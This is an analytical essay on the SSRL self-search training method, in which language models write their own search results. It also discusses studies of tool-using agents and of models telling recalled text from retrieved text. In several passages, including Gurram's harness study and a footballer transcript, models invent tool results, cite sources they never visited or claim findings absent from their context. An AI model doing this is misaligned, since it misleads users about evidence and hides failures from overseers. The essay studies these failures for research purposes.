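Fan and colleagues nevertheless present self-search as a remedy for false statements. In the abstract, they say SSRL has "the potential of leveraging internal knowledge to reduce hallucination". They make a stronger claim in the introduction, where they describe the trained models as providers of world knowledge, "thus reducing hallucination".

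The evidence for this is that final answers became more accurate after training. If hallucination means giving a wrong final answer, the trained model does hallucinate less than the untrained one.

A transcript contains many statements besides the answer, and Fan and colleagues did not measure how many of them were true. A false birth date appears three times in the information blocks of the transcript about Ben-Eliezer and Pociask, and both false years appear again in its reasoning. The transcript still counts as a success in the evaluation. The prompt also specifies a brief answer "without detailed illustrations" and has no instruction to cite sources, so the experiments could not show whether the models cite them correctly.

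Even for final answers, accuracy is an imperfect measure of hallucination, because it counts false answers and refusals as equally wrong. Before training, a model might get 25 of 100 questions right, decline to answer 30 and get 45 wrong. If it then answered all 100 after training and got 43 right, its accuracy would rise by 18 percentage points, but it would give 57 false answers instead of 45. Fan and colleagues do not report how often their models declined to answer, so it's unclear whether anything like this happened.

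Part of the gain in accuracy may also come from models learning to answer briefly, which can raise the score without making them any more truthful. Fan and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. In one of their prompt-only transcripts, the question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and the reference answer is "yes". The model correctly answers that they did and adds that both are American, but this longer answer would fail under a strict matching rule. The five transcripts from trained models all end in short answers, such as "2017" or "Yes".

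This would matter less in the comparison with the Llama model trained without a search format, which presumably also learned to be brief. Self-search still performed better there, but that doesn't show whether the search results became more truthful.

Testing the claim about hallucination directly would require checking whether the statements in the information blocks are true, both before and after training. It would be important to report both the share and the number of false statements, because a model that searches more often could make fewer errors per result but more per transcript.

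### Does false evidence lower accuracy?

There is a good reply to the worry about the reward. False search results should, on average, lead to more wrong answers, so a reward for right answers should favour true recall even if it never checks the results. For transcripts in the correct format, the size of this indirect preference is easy to calculate:

average reward with true results − average reward with false results = 0.9 × [P(right | true results) − P(right | false results)]

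P(right | true results) is the chance that the answer is right when the search results are true, and P(right | false results) is the chance that it is right when they are false. The more the first exceeds the second, the more the training rewards recalling the facts correctly.

On some questions the difference in reward should be very large. A model has to identify a film's director before it can name the director's mother, and the mother of the wrong director is almost certainly the wrong answer. Suppose, for illustration, that true results lead to the right answer 90 percent of the time and false results only 5 percent of the time. True results then raise the average reward by 0.77. Both of Qwen3's answers about *Polish-Russian War* were wrong because it misidentified the director.

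The question about Scott Derrickson shows the same effect. Fan and colleagues tried two prompting methods on it. With one, the model wrote five short documents about Derrickson, which gave his birth year correctly as 1966 but said he grew up in Ontario, Canada. It then wrongly answered that he and Ed Wood had different nationalities. With the other method, the model wrote that both men were American and answered correctly. If the answers had been short enough for a correct one to match the reference, the response with the true information would have earned a reward of 1 and the other 0.1.

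The rise in accuracy after self-search training also supports the reply, since more accurate recall plausibly explains part of the rise. The collapse of training with a frozen copy supports it too, if training collapsed because the copy's recall could not improve.

The indirect preference is weaker when the answer depends less on the facts. If the question is who is older, the model can get both dates wrong and still get the order right. If true dates led to the right answer 95 percent of the time and false dates 50 percent of the time, the advantage of true recall would fall to about 0.41. For a detail that doesn't affect the answer, such as the family of *Dictyosperma*, the advantage would be close to zero.

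The mask also weakens the preference for true results. It stops training from directly reinforcing the results that precede a right answer, whether they are true or false, so any improvement in recall has to be indirect.

In the variant that uses the model's own majority vote as the target, even a false final answer would earn the full reward if the model repeated it often enough in its 32 attempts at a question. Accuracy against the real reference answers nevertheless rose. The smaller Llama Instruct model averaged 56.1 percent, compared with 35.2 percent after standard self-search training.

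This suggests that a model's most consistent answers are often true, which again supports the reply. The improvement is a little surprising, because majority voting without training had brought only marginal gains. The two training methods also used different questions. The variant trained on the benchmarks later used for testing, though without their answers, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how the model would do on new questions.

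Even if the reply is right about facts, it does not extend to sources. Suppose a model remembered so well that every fact in its information blocks was true. It could still write "According to IMDb" before each one and earn the full reward every time. The model never visits IMDb during self-search training, so the phrase never describes something it has looked up, but removing it would not make the final answer more accurate.

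Starting a passage with "According to Wikipedia" might even help a model recall facts more accurately, because it could prompt the model to continue in the style of the encyclopaedic text in its original training. If so, the reward would indirectly reinforce false attributions, because they lead to more right answers. Fan and colleagues did not test this. A simple test would be to remove the source names from the information blocks, let the model continue from there, and see whether its accuracy changes.

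## What happens when the trained model is connected to a real search engine?

Self-search training teaches a model to write its own search results after each query. When the model is connected to a real search engine, the harness has to stop generation at the end of each query and insert the engine's results, because the model was never trained to stop there.

### Stopping the model after a query

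Search-R1's harness stops the model at the tag that closes each query, and a self-search model needs to be stopped there too. The text that triggers the stop is called a stop sequence. An introductory notebook from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, uses "Observation:" as its stop sequence because that word marks where a tool's output belongs. Stopping on the word leaves it out of the text, so a correction to the notebook adds it back. Without the correction, the tool's output would follow the model's own words with no label between them.

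If the harness doesn't stop the model after a query, the model can go on to write the search results itself. Self-search training probably makes this more likely, since its format check requires an information block directly after every query. But untrained models also wrote their own results when they were given a search prompt and no search engine, so the harness needs to stop any search agent after each query.

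A harness can also wait until the model finishes its response before it corrects the transcript. In one experiment, Fan and colleagues took a complete response, replaced one of the search results the model had invented with text from a real search engine, and had the model generate a new final answer.

The researchers also edited the real search results before the model saw them, using rules that removed patterns absent from the training data. This should make the real results easier for the model to use, but it also makes them look more like the results the model generates itself, which removes clues that could help the model tell the two apart.

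Real search results still contain some clues to their origin. In the two transcripts that Fan and colleagues publish from this experiment, several real results break off mid-sentence, as search engine extracts often do. One ends with James Madison, "who served as the fourth." However, none of the results includes a page title, website name or web address, so a model would have no source to cite, even though the text came from a real page.

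### Scores with real results

Fan and colleagues tested four self-search models by replacing only the first invented result, up to three, or all of them with real results. In the first two settings, the model's own text apparently stayed in place for any later searches. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on the same six question sets as before.

| Model | Own results only | First result real | Up to three real | All real |
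|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.1 | 41.6 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.0 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.2 | 38.0 | 47.9 | 46.8 |

Three of the four models improved. The larger Qwen model gained the most, 17.7 points with up to three real results. The larger Llama model, which had the best score from memory, did worse in all three settings.

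The larger self-search Qwen model also scored about 10 points higher than the ZeroSearch version of the same model, which averaged 37.5 percent with Google. The two scored almost the same on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, whose questions mostly ask for a single fact. The self-search model did better on the sets that require several facts, such as 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it scored 53.4 percent to ZeroSearch's 35.2. But Fan and colleagues limited ZeroSearch to two turns, which may have lowered its scores on these multi-fact questions.

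It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from self-search training. A search engine helps many models without this training, and Fan and colleagues don't report how the untrained Qwen models did with the same real results. For the Llama models, they report a rough equivalent, in which the untrained model received Google results along with the question. The smaller Llama model averaged 24.9 percent in this test, far below the 41.9 percent it reached after self-search training. The larger one averaged 39.2 percent, about the same as the self-search model with all real results.

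### Why the larger Llama model did worse

The larger Llama model's score fell mostly on questions about single facts. With one real result, it dropped from 48.0 to 39.4 percent on Natural Questions and from 62.6 to 55.8 percent on TriviaQA. The score rose by 2.6 points on MuSiQue and 4.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts.

One explanation is that the model could already recall many of the single facts, so real results added little and sometimes misled it. Another, suggested by Fan and colleagues, is that the model struggles with real results because they differ from the ones it wrote in training.

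The ZeroSearch version of the same model supports Fan and colleagues' explanation. It started from the same weights and practised with documents written by a separate language model. With Google, it scored 48.2 percent on Natural Questions and 68.2 percent on TriviaQA, while the self-search model with all real results scored 39.6 and 54.6 percent. So real results don't harm this model in general. The comparison isn't exact, since they used either Google or a local collection of documents for the self-search models and don't say which produced each score. Still, it suggests that practising only on its own text left the self-search model worse at reading text from other sources.

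If so, the model responds differently to real and invented results even though the tags are identical. This doesn't show that it can identify the source of a result, because an unfamiliar style alone could lower its accuracy.

### Questions the models cannot answer from memory

The benefit of real search was clearest on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Fan and colleagues tested the four models on a sample of 200 of these questions.

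| Model | From memory | With real search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.0 | 51.0 |

The larger Qwen model's score rose from 4.0 to 51.0 percent. It could recall very few of these answers, so most of its correct ones must have come from the search results. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that a self-search model ignores whatever the engine returns and keeps answering from memory.

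The ranking also reversed with real search. The larger Llama model, which had recalled the most answers, did worst, and the two Qwen models, which had recalled the fewest, did best. With 200 questions, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the gap between 35 and 51 percent is probably not due to chance. A model that often finds good answers in its own memory may give less weight to real search results, but four models are too few to establish this.

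These scores also give little information about why answers were wrong. Even the best models got about half the questions wrong with a search engine connected. Exact-match scoring counts an error the same way whether the model misread a page, found nothing useful, or fell back on a false memory and presented it as something it had found.

### Replacing the first or the last result

In the experiment that replaced a single result, Fan and colleagues compared replacing the first one with replacing the last.

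| Model | Own results only | First replaced | Last replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.2 | 40.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.1 | 41.6 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.0 | 30.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.2 | 36.5 | 28.2 |

A real search result at the start of the response helped three of the four models. When the real result came at the end, every score was slightly lower than with no real results. Fan and colleagues conclude that the first result acts as an anchor for the rest of the response.

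The last result may have done so little because it came too late, after the model had settled on an answer based on search results it had invented earlier. Or the last search may usually be redundant. In the published transcripts, self-search models often end by repeating a query they have already answered, and a real result would add nothing if the earlier answer was right.

The first explanation would be more worrying for a reader, because text from a real page would appear right before an answer that came from invented results earlier in the transcript. Checking whether the final answer changed when the last result contradicted it would help distinguish the two explanations, but Fan and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

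### Recalled and real results in one transcript

Because the models could answer some questions from memory, Fan and colleagues also tried using the real search engine only when a model seemed uncertain, a method they call entropy-guided search.

Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities for the next token are:

H = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v, and p(v) is the probability of token v. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99 percent and the other 1 percent, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. A high value means the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain.

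If entropy rises during a search query, the harness sends the query to the real engine. Otherwise the model writes the result itself. Fan and colleagues say that this test applies to the initial query, but also that the first query always goes to the real engine, so the test presumably decides what happens afterwards.

| Model | Accuracy, all real | Accuracy, entropy-guided | Searches, all real | Searches, entropy-guided |
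|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.8 | 41.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.2 | 41.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.0 | 33.9 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.8 | 43.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

The number of searches per question fell by 20 to 42 percent. Accuracy changed little for three models and dropped by 3.4 points for the larger Qwen model. On SimpleQA, where memory helps little, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 6 points for all four models.

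Fan and colleagues present the reduction as a cost saving. But their count for the entropy-guided method includes the searches that the model answered itself, which have no search fees, so the number of paid searches may have fallen further than the table shows.

The test also measures the wrong kind of uncertainty for deciding whether to trust a memory. A model can be sure how to word a query without knowing the answer. "Birth year of Aryeh Ben-Eliezer" is an easy query to write, but the self-search model followed it with a false date, which entropy-guided search could have left in place.

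The more basic problem for provenance is that retrieved and recalled results go into identical information blocks. Suppose an agent searches for a bridge's designer and receives a real page, then searches for the opening date and writes the result from memory. The tags on the two blocks don't show that only one contains evidence. When the model later writes "Based on the information, …", the phrase refers to both blocks. Because some blocks would come from the model's own memory, a model could no longer learn the simple rule that information blocks come from outside.

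One of the published transcripts may already show this kind of mixture. The question was who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded. The model searched for the year and received 1812. It then searched for the president in 1812 and received a biographical extract about James Madison, which gave his exact dates of birth and death and was cut off in mid-sentence. It searched twice more. The fourth query was word for word the same as the second, but this time the result was one tidy sentence giving the years of Madison's presidency.

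A real search engine can return different extracts for the same query. But if this transcript comes from the setting with up to three real results, the model wrote the fourth one itself. Fan and colleagues don't say which setting they used, and readers can't tell from the transcript alone. The answer, Madison, is correct either way. The harness could record which results it inserted, but that record would help readers only if it were kept with the transcript.

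### A model that relies too much on memory

Fan and colleagues also connected real search to models trained on the models' own majority votes, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The TTRL models had scored much better from memory than the standard self-search models, but real search results no longer helped. The smaller Llama model's average fell from 56.1 to 54.5 percent, and the smaller Qwen model's from 43.5 to 42.9. On BrowseComp, the set of very hard web-browsing questions, the Llama model fell from 6.2 to 4.1 percent and the Qwen model from 3.9 to 1.4.

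Fan and colleagues conclude that these models rely too much on internal knowledge and adapt poorly to real search. They found that the models made only one search for almost every question, even on BrowseComp. The models also tended to pick a candidate answer and then check it, whereas a researcher would usually follow the clues in the question one by one.

The evidence for this is mixed. The Llama model did worse with real search on all six main question sets. The Qwen model did slightly better on four of them, and most of its overall loss came from Bamboogle, the smallest set. Both models had also trained on the test questions, so they may have settled on an answer to each one during training. In that case, a search result could only confirm the answer or interfere with it. Real search might help them more on new questions.

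The clearest illustration is a pair of transcripts in which the TTRL-trained Llama model answers the same BrowseComp question, once from memory and once with real search. The question asks how many league goals a footballer scored for a club that swapped him for another player in the 2010s. The clues include the number of articles a website wrote about the footballer, a coaching job in 2020, and a castle in the town where the other player ended his career. The reference answer is 76.

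Working from memory, the model wrote the query "Professional football player transferred in 2010s". It then wrote a search result that named Daniel Sturridge and described a career that seems to fit the clues, including a transfer from Manchester City to Liverpool, a coaching role at Middlesbrough, and 76 league goals for Manchester City. Sturridge is a real player, but most of these details are false. He joined Liverpool from Chelsea and scored five league goals for Manchester City. The model's final answer, 76, still matches the reference answer.

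No search engine could have written that result from the query, which doesn't mention an exchange, a castle or league goals and would fit thousands of players. The result covers these details because the model wrote it with the whole question in context, whereas a real engine receives only the query. A vague query therefore does no harm in self-search, because the model can draw on the whole transcript when it writes the text that follows.

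The model sent the same query to the real search engine and got back one passage about Cristiano Ronaldo's record transfer to Real Madrid and another about transfers in American college football. Neither was relevant to the question. The model then wrote "Since I found the player", followed by a plan to search for his league goals, but it answered 105 without searching again. It never named the player, and the number 105 doesn't appear in the search results.

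This is the closest the published SSRL material comes to showing a model confuse recalled knowledge with retrieved evidence. The model treated an information block as if it contained something that wasn't there. It had written almost the same sentence, "Since I found the player's name", after its own invented result, where a name did appear. It may have learned to write this sentence after any search result, whatever it contains.

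But one transcript can't show that training caused the error. The model is small, the question is extremely hard, and Fan and colleagues don't show what the model did with it before training. They also chose the example to illustrate over-reliance on memory. The standard self-search models seem to behave better. In the Citibank transcript, the model generated a precise query, received a year, and used that year in its next query.

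### Habits that pay off only in simulation

Vague queries work with a simulated search engine but fail with a real one, and the same may be true of searching more often. In *CuSearch*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with ZeroSearch's simulator. At each training step, they generated more attempts than they needed and kept those with the most searches. They reasoned that the model can learn more from these attempts because they contain more decisions about what to search for.

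In tests with the simulator, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 44.5 percent with standard training and 56.3 percent with the method, a gain of 11.8 points. When Shen and colleagues tested the same models with a real search service, the scores were 40.1 and 45.2 percent, so the gain shrank to 5.1 points. On MuSiQue, the gain shrank from 12.2 points to 1.6.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that part of the benefit depends on the kind of results the simulator returns. ZeroSearch's simulator has the correct answer in its prompt during training. If that was also true in Shen and colleagues' tests, each extra search gave the agent another chance to receive the answer, which a real engine wouldn't offer. They don't discuss this possibility.

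The remaining 5.1 points show that some of what the agent learned carries over. The experiment didn't test self-search, though, because the agent never wrote its own search results. The sim-to-real scores of the Qwen models suggest that many of a self-search model's habits still work with a real search engine, even though the model practises in an environment that is even less like one.

A real engine can also fail to return anything. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how 21 models handle such failures. When a model made its first tool call, the harness returned an error message, such as a timeout or a notice that the agent had sent too many requests. The model then had one more turn to recover. These errors cut accuracy by roughly 30 percent, and larger models did not reliably handle them better.

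None of these were self-search models, which have even less experience of failed searches because they write their own results during training and never query a server. If a real search timed out, a self-search model might try again or supply the missing result from memory, as it did throughout training. No published SSRL experiment covers this case.

### When the harness does not stop the model

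A faulty harness can produce the same kind of invented results in models that never had self-search training. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) studied 13 agents with simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. The tools are ordinary programs that return fixed data for each request, so researchers can check exactly what an agent received.

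The agents write a line beginning "Action:" to call a tool and a line beginning "Final Answer:" when they have finished. The harness had no stop sequence, and it looked for the final answer first. If a model wrote both lines in one response, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the action. An agent could therefore request the weather in Mumbai, make up a temperature and finish.

Gurram counted how often agents reported a tool's result when no tool had returned anything. In the November revision of the study, the rate ranged from 0 percent for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5 percent for Hermes-3, an open model based on Llama. These are minimum figures, because the rule that identified the cases missed about a third of those that a language model judge found. The rate for Gemini-2.0-Flash was 38.5 percent by the rule and 65.5 percent by the judge's labels.

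The harness accounts for much of this. Among the commercial models, the harness carried out no tool calls in 469 traces (records of an agent's run). In 462 of them, the model had written an action and a final answer together. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 percent of its traces with this harness, but in 93.5 percent when it could use its built-in format for calling tools.

Because the harness lacked a stop sequence, both models could invent a result, but GPT-4.1-mini did so far more often. According to the judge, it reported an invented result in 28 of its 30 traces without a tool call, compared with 29 of 120 for GPT-4o-mini.

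Judging agents only by their answers can hide the problem. On tasks with a checkable result, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4 percent under a simple test that looks for words from a reference text. When Gurram checked which tools had run and what they had returned, the score was 5.6 percent. The answers also misled three annotators who labelled a sample of traces. In eight of their 18 disagreements with Gurram's checker, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

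Gurram suggests three fixes: adding a stop sequence after each action, using models' built-in tool formats, or having the harness reject any final answer that follows an action it hasn't run. All three address cases where the agent invents a tool's result instead of waiting for the tool to run. They don't help when the tool does run and the agent misreads the result.

To study that case, Gurram secretly changed one detail in the agent's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester, so the agent received real output for the wrong city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. Where the altered call ran without technical errors, it rose from 26.3 to 71.0 percent. It was rare for an agent to notice the mismatch and repeat the call correctly. The footballer transcript shows a similar failure after self-search training,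 but these agents had no such training, so accepting an irrelevant result is a more general weakness.

Gurram also ran a small pilot in which four OpenAI models each attempted the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including a web search engine and a calculator. The models gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 13.8 percent of the simulated runs and 11.6 percent of the real ones. The 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance, and it fell within the 10-point margin that Gurram had set in advance for calling the two conditions equivalent. However, GPT-4.1 invented results less often with real tools, by 8.8 points.

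The pilot used the same models in both conditions, and the simulated tools returned their own output, so the models never had to generate it themselves. The pilot therefore doesn't test the effects of training and isn't evidence that training with simulated search is harmless. It mainly suggests that whether an agent uses a tool matters more than what kind of tool it is. In 33 pairs of runs, the agent invented a result in one condition but not the other. In 23 of these pairs, the runs diverged before any tool ran, because the model called a tool in only one of them.

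## Can a language model tell what it recalled from what it read?

Once a self-search model has a real search engine, its transcript can contain both web text and recalled text, sometimes in identical information blocks. The model would have to tell the two apart to credit each claim to the right source. People face a similar task with their own memories.

### Reality monitoring in people

In 1981, the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published an influential account of reality monitoring, which is how people distinguish memories of things they perceived from memories of things they imagined. In 1993, Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended it to other questions about sources, such as which of two people made a remark. On this account, memories have no labels showing where they came from, so people infer the source from a memory's qualities. Memories of things perceived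 usually have more detail about sensation, time and place, while memories of things imagined usually have more traces of the mental effort that produced them.

These cues can mislead. Someone who vividly imagines locking the front door may later remember the click of the lock and conclude that they locked it, because the imagined scene has the sensory detail of a real one. Thoughts that come without effort can also mislead. In a classic type of experiment, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and later remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, explain that related words come to mind so easily that they leave little trace of having been thought up. In tests with word pairs, people also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw.

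### Memory in the weights, text in the context

A language model can draw on its weights and on its context, which is all the text it is currently processing, including the question, its own earlier output and any search results. A fact stored in the weights has no source attached, much as a person may know a country's capital without remembering where they learned it.

A model's context is more like a written record than a memory, because tags can mark the source of each passage and the model can refer back to them at any later step. If the tags are reliable, it should in principle be easy to tell retrieved text from the model's own. Self-search removes this advantage because, throughout training, the model itself writes the text inside the information tags.

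Even reliable tags would not rule out post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then cites a page that agrees.

### A memory test with word pairs

Ranjan and colleagues adapted a word-pair test designed for people and gave it to six open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama families. In half the trials, the model received two words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received one word and had to make up a second. In both cases, it then had to classify the second word as external (supplied by the user) or internal (its own).

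When this question came right after each pair, all six models identified every one of their own words. The word was still in the recent text, so this barely tested memory. Scores for supplied words ranged from about chance to 100 percent. A model was much more likely to get the source wrong if it had written a different word instead of copying the supplied one. In those cases, it's debatable whose word it was.

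In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before classifying any words. Without feedback, they correctly attributed only 38.5 percent of their own words, compared with 76.3 percent of the supplied ones.

Much of the models' apparent advantage in remembering supplied words comes from a tendency to answer "external". They gave that answer for 76.3 percent of the supplied words and for 61.5 percent of their own. A model that answered "external" 70 percent of the time, regardless of the word, would also score well on supplied words and badly on its own.

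A standard measure called d′ separates real discrimination from this kind of habit:

d′ = z(share of own words called internal) − z(share of supplied words called internal)

Here, z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model can't tell the two kinds of word apart. Without feedback, most models scored close to 0, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 2.0 in the shorter test and 1.6 in the longer one. A model that favours neither answer would score 2 if it got about 84 percent of each kind of word right. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs.

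Telling the models after each trial whether they were right brought both averages to about 57 percent, but individual models reacted very differently. Llama 3.3 improved slightly in the shorter test, while one of the smallest Gemma models began to give mostly reversed answers. After the delay, the models' stated confidence also had almost no relation to whether they were right.

The delay differs from forgetting in people because the questions came in the same conversation as the word pairs, so the evidence was, in principle, still available. The second word always appeared in the model's reply, but it appeared in the user's message only if the user had supplied it. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default, and if that was too short for the whole conversation, some early pairs may have been cut from the model's input. The researchers also didn't test retrieved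 documents, which are longer and more distinctive than single words.

### Recognising text without reliable tags

If the tags don't show who wrote a passage, a model might still recognise its own writing by how it reads. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of cognitive tests for language models, calls this "amnesic authorship attribution". The model has no memory of writing the text and can only judge whether it resembles what it would write.

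Models do poorly when asked directly whether they wrote a given text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most were right less than 90 percent of the time. If one text in ten was theirs, they would have scored 90 percent by always answering "no". The models rarely answered "yes". Asked to name which of ten models had written a text, they did about as well as guessing.

Measurements inside the models suggest that they hold more information about authorship than their answers show. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes classifiers that use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to separate its own summaries from human ones. These classifiers consistently did better than a simpler test based on how predictable each summary was to the model. For one model, the human summaries tended to be more predictable than its own.

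G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs that models recognize their own text. Five instruction-tuned models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had the lowest entropy, meaning it was most certain about the next token, when reading its own answers. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

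The effect also depended on training. G. and Lindsey tested OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, at several stages of training. The effect was essentially absent in the base model, appeared after fine-tuning on example replies, and grew stronger after reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

The effect seems to depend partly on surprise. The surprise S of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token before reading it. The entropy H is the average surprise the model expects. G. and Lindsey found that the change in entropy after each new token roughly follows

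ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The fraction (S − H) / H measures how much more surprising the token was than expected, and a is the model's sensitivity to it. The constant β was near zero for ordinary web text and strongly negative in chat format. In a chat, the model therefore becomes more certain after each token about as surprising as expected, and less certain after a very surprising one. Text from another author contains more surprising tokens, so it leaves the model less certain of what comes next.

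A model can also detect text in its reply that it didn't write when asked about it. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but they began its reply with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone else had written the beginning. In five such tests with different topics, it assigned the correct answer a probability of 56 to 99 percent.

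To find out how the model did this, the researchers replaced its internal record of the question with the record of a question about haggis. The probability of detecting the planted words fell below 1 percent on four topics and to 16 percent on the fifth. The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer. The model therefore seems to compare the text with its original intention only when it has to give a verdict, and to use a different mechanism from the one that responds to surprise.

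*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to fool this kind of check. The researchers forced an unrelated word into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether the model had meant to say it, and the model usually called the word an accident. When they planted the matching concept in the model's activations before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes invented a reason for it. Planting the concept after the word did not have this effect.

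Neither experiment covers a search agent whose own text alternates with retrieved documents, and G. and Lindsey say they don't know how recognition works in that setting. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides more direct evidence on tags. It found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking follows the style of a text more than its tags.

### When a generated and a retrieved passage disagree

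Recognising who wrote a passage matters less if the model gives the right passage more weight anyway. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested whether four models do this. For each question, the model wrote a background passage from memory, and a retrieval system supplied a Wikipedia passage of similar length. The researchers kept only the questions where exactly one of the two passages led the model to the right answer, then gave the model both passages in random order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions.

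| Model | Only the generated passage is right | Only the retrieved passage is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 90.2 | 18.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 70.8 | 21.5 |

Each model had answered all these questions correctly when it was given only the correct passage. When it was given both passages, it usually followed the generated one, whether or not that passage was correct. The models also favoured passages written by other language models, though usually less strongly than their own.

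The researchers measured this preference as

preference = (g − r) / (g + r)

where g is the share of answers that match the generated passage and r the share that match the retrieved one. A score of 1 means that the model always follows the generated passage, and −1 means that it always follows the retrieved one.

The researchers tested whether the model prefers generated passages because they agree with its parametric knowledge. They selected questions to which the model, without any passage, gave an answer that matched neither passage. GPT-3.5's preference for the generated passage hardly changed, at 0.68 compared with 0.66 before. They conclude that agreement with parametric knowledge is not the main cause. But the generated passage also came from the model's weights, so the test rules out only agreement with the answer the model gives without a passage.

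Two other explanations fit the results better. The generated passages were more similar to the question than the retrieved ones, and the models' preference for them was stronger where this difference was larger. The generated passages were also more complete, since retrieved passages often start or stop in the middle of a topic. When the researchers had the models write longer passages and cut them to length at the end of a sentence, GPT-3.5's preference for generated passages fell from 0.75 to 0.49, and that of the larger Llama 2 model fell from 0.61 to 0.26.

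Other studies found little sign of a general preference for text written by language models. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 rewrite human passages, and made versions with false answers. When the models rated the general quality of the passages, both preferred the rewritten ones. When they rated how well a passage would help answer a question, GPT-3.5 no longer had a significant preference, but Llama 2 still did. When the models had to answer from two passages, they showed no overall preference for their own text, and factual accuracy strongly influenced their answers.

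Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, gave four newer models Wikipedia pages, either unchanged or in one of 13 altered forms, such as summaries and paraphrases. For three of the models, accuracy depended mainly on whether the page still contained the answer. Qwen 3.5, for example, answered 81.3 percent of questions correctly with the original pages and 81.2 percent with paraphrases by a Llama model. The fourth model seemed more sensitive to length. None of the four consistently favoured rewrites by a model from its own family.

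These results don't contradict *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, because the rewritten passages began as human text, while the passages in the earlier study were generated from a model's memory. Together, the studies suggest that what a passage contains and how directly it addresses the question matter more than who wrote it. Favoring passages on that basis offers little protection against an invented one, which can address the question directly and still be wrong.

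### Choosing between context and memory

A model can also ignore the context and answer from its weights. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested how this choice depends on the stated authority of a claim in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* In one prompt, they told the model that grass is definitely purple, and in another, that this was an unverified rumour. The model then had to complete the sentence "The grass is".

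On prompts like these, Qwen2.5-7B followed the context about 90 percent of the time when a false claim sounded authoritative and 14 percent when the same claim sounded doubtful. Naming a credible source, citing evidence or mentioning a consensus seemed to have a similar effect. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made almost no difference.

Shih and colleagues then looked for the internal signal behind this effect. They compared activations for authoritative and doubtful claims that were true, so that context and memory agreed. The average difference gave them a direction in the model's activations that represents authority. Next, they took pairs of prompts with the same false claim and swapped the amount of activation along this direction between the authoritative version and the doubtful one. They measured the effect as

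gap closure = [(p_D* − p_D) + (p_A − p_A*)] / (p_A − p_D)

Here, p_A and p_D are the shares of authoritative and doubtful prompts on which the model followed the context, and the asterisks mark the shares after the swap.

Gap closure adds the effects of two swaps, so a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200 percent. The score was 68 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, 56 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 30 percent for OLMo-2-7B. On average, each swap in Qwen moved the model about a third of the way to the other behaviour. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect. The signal therefore contributes to the choice but doesn't determine it alone.

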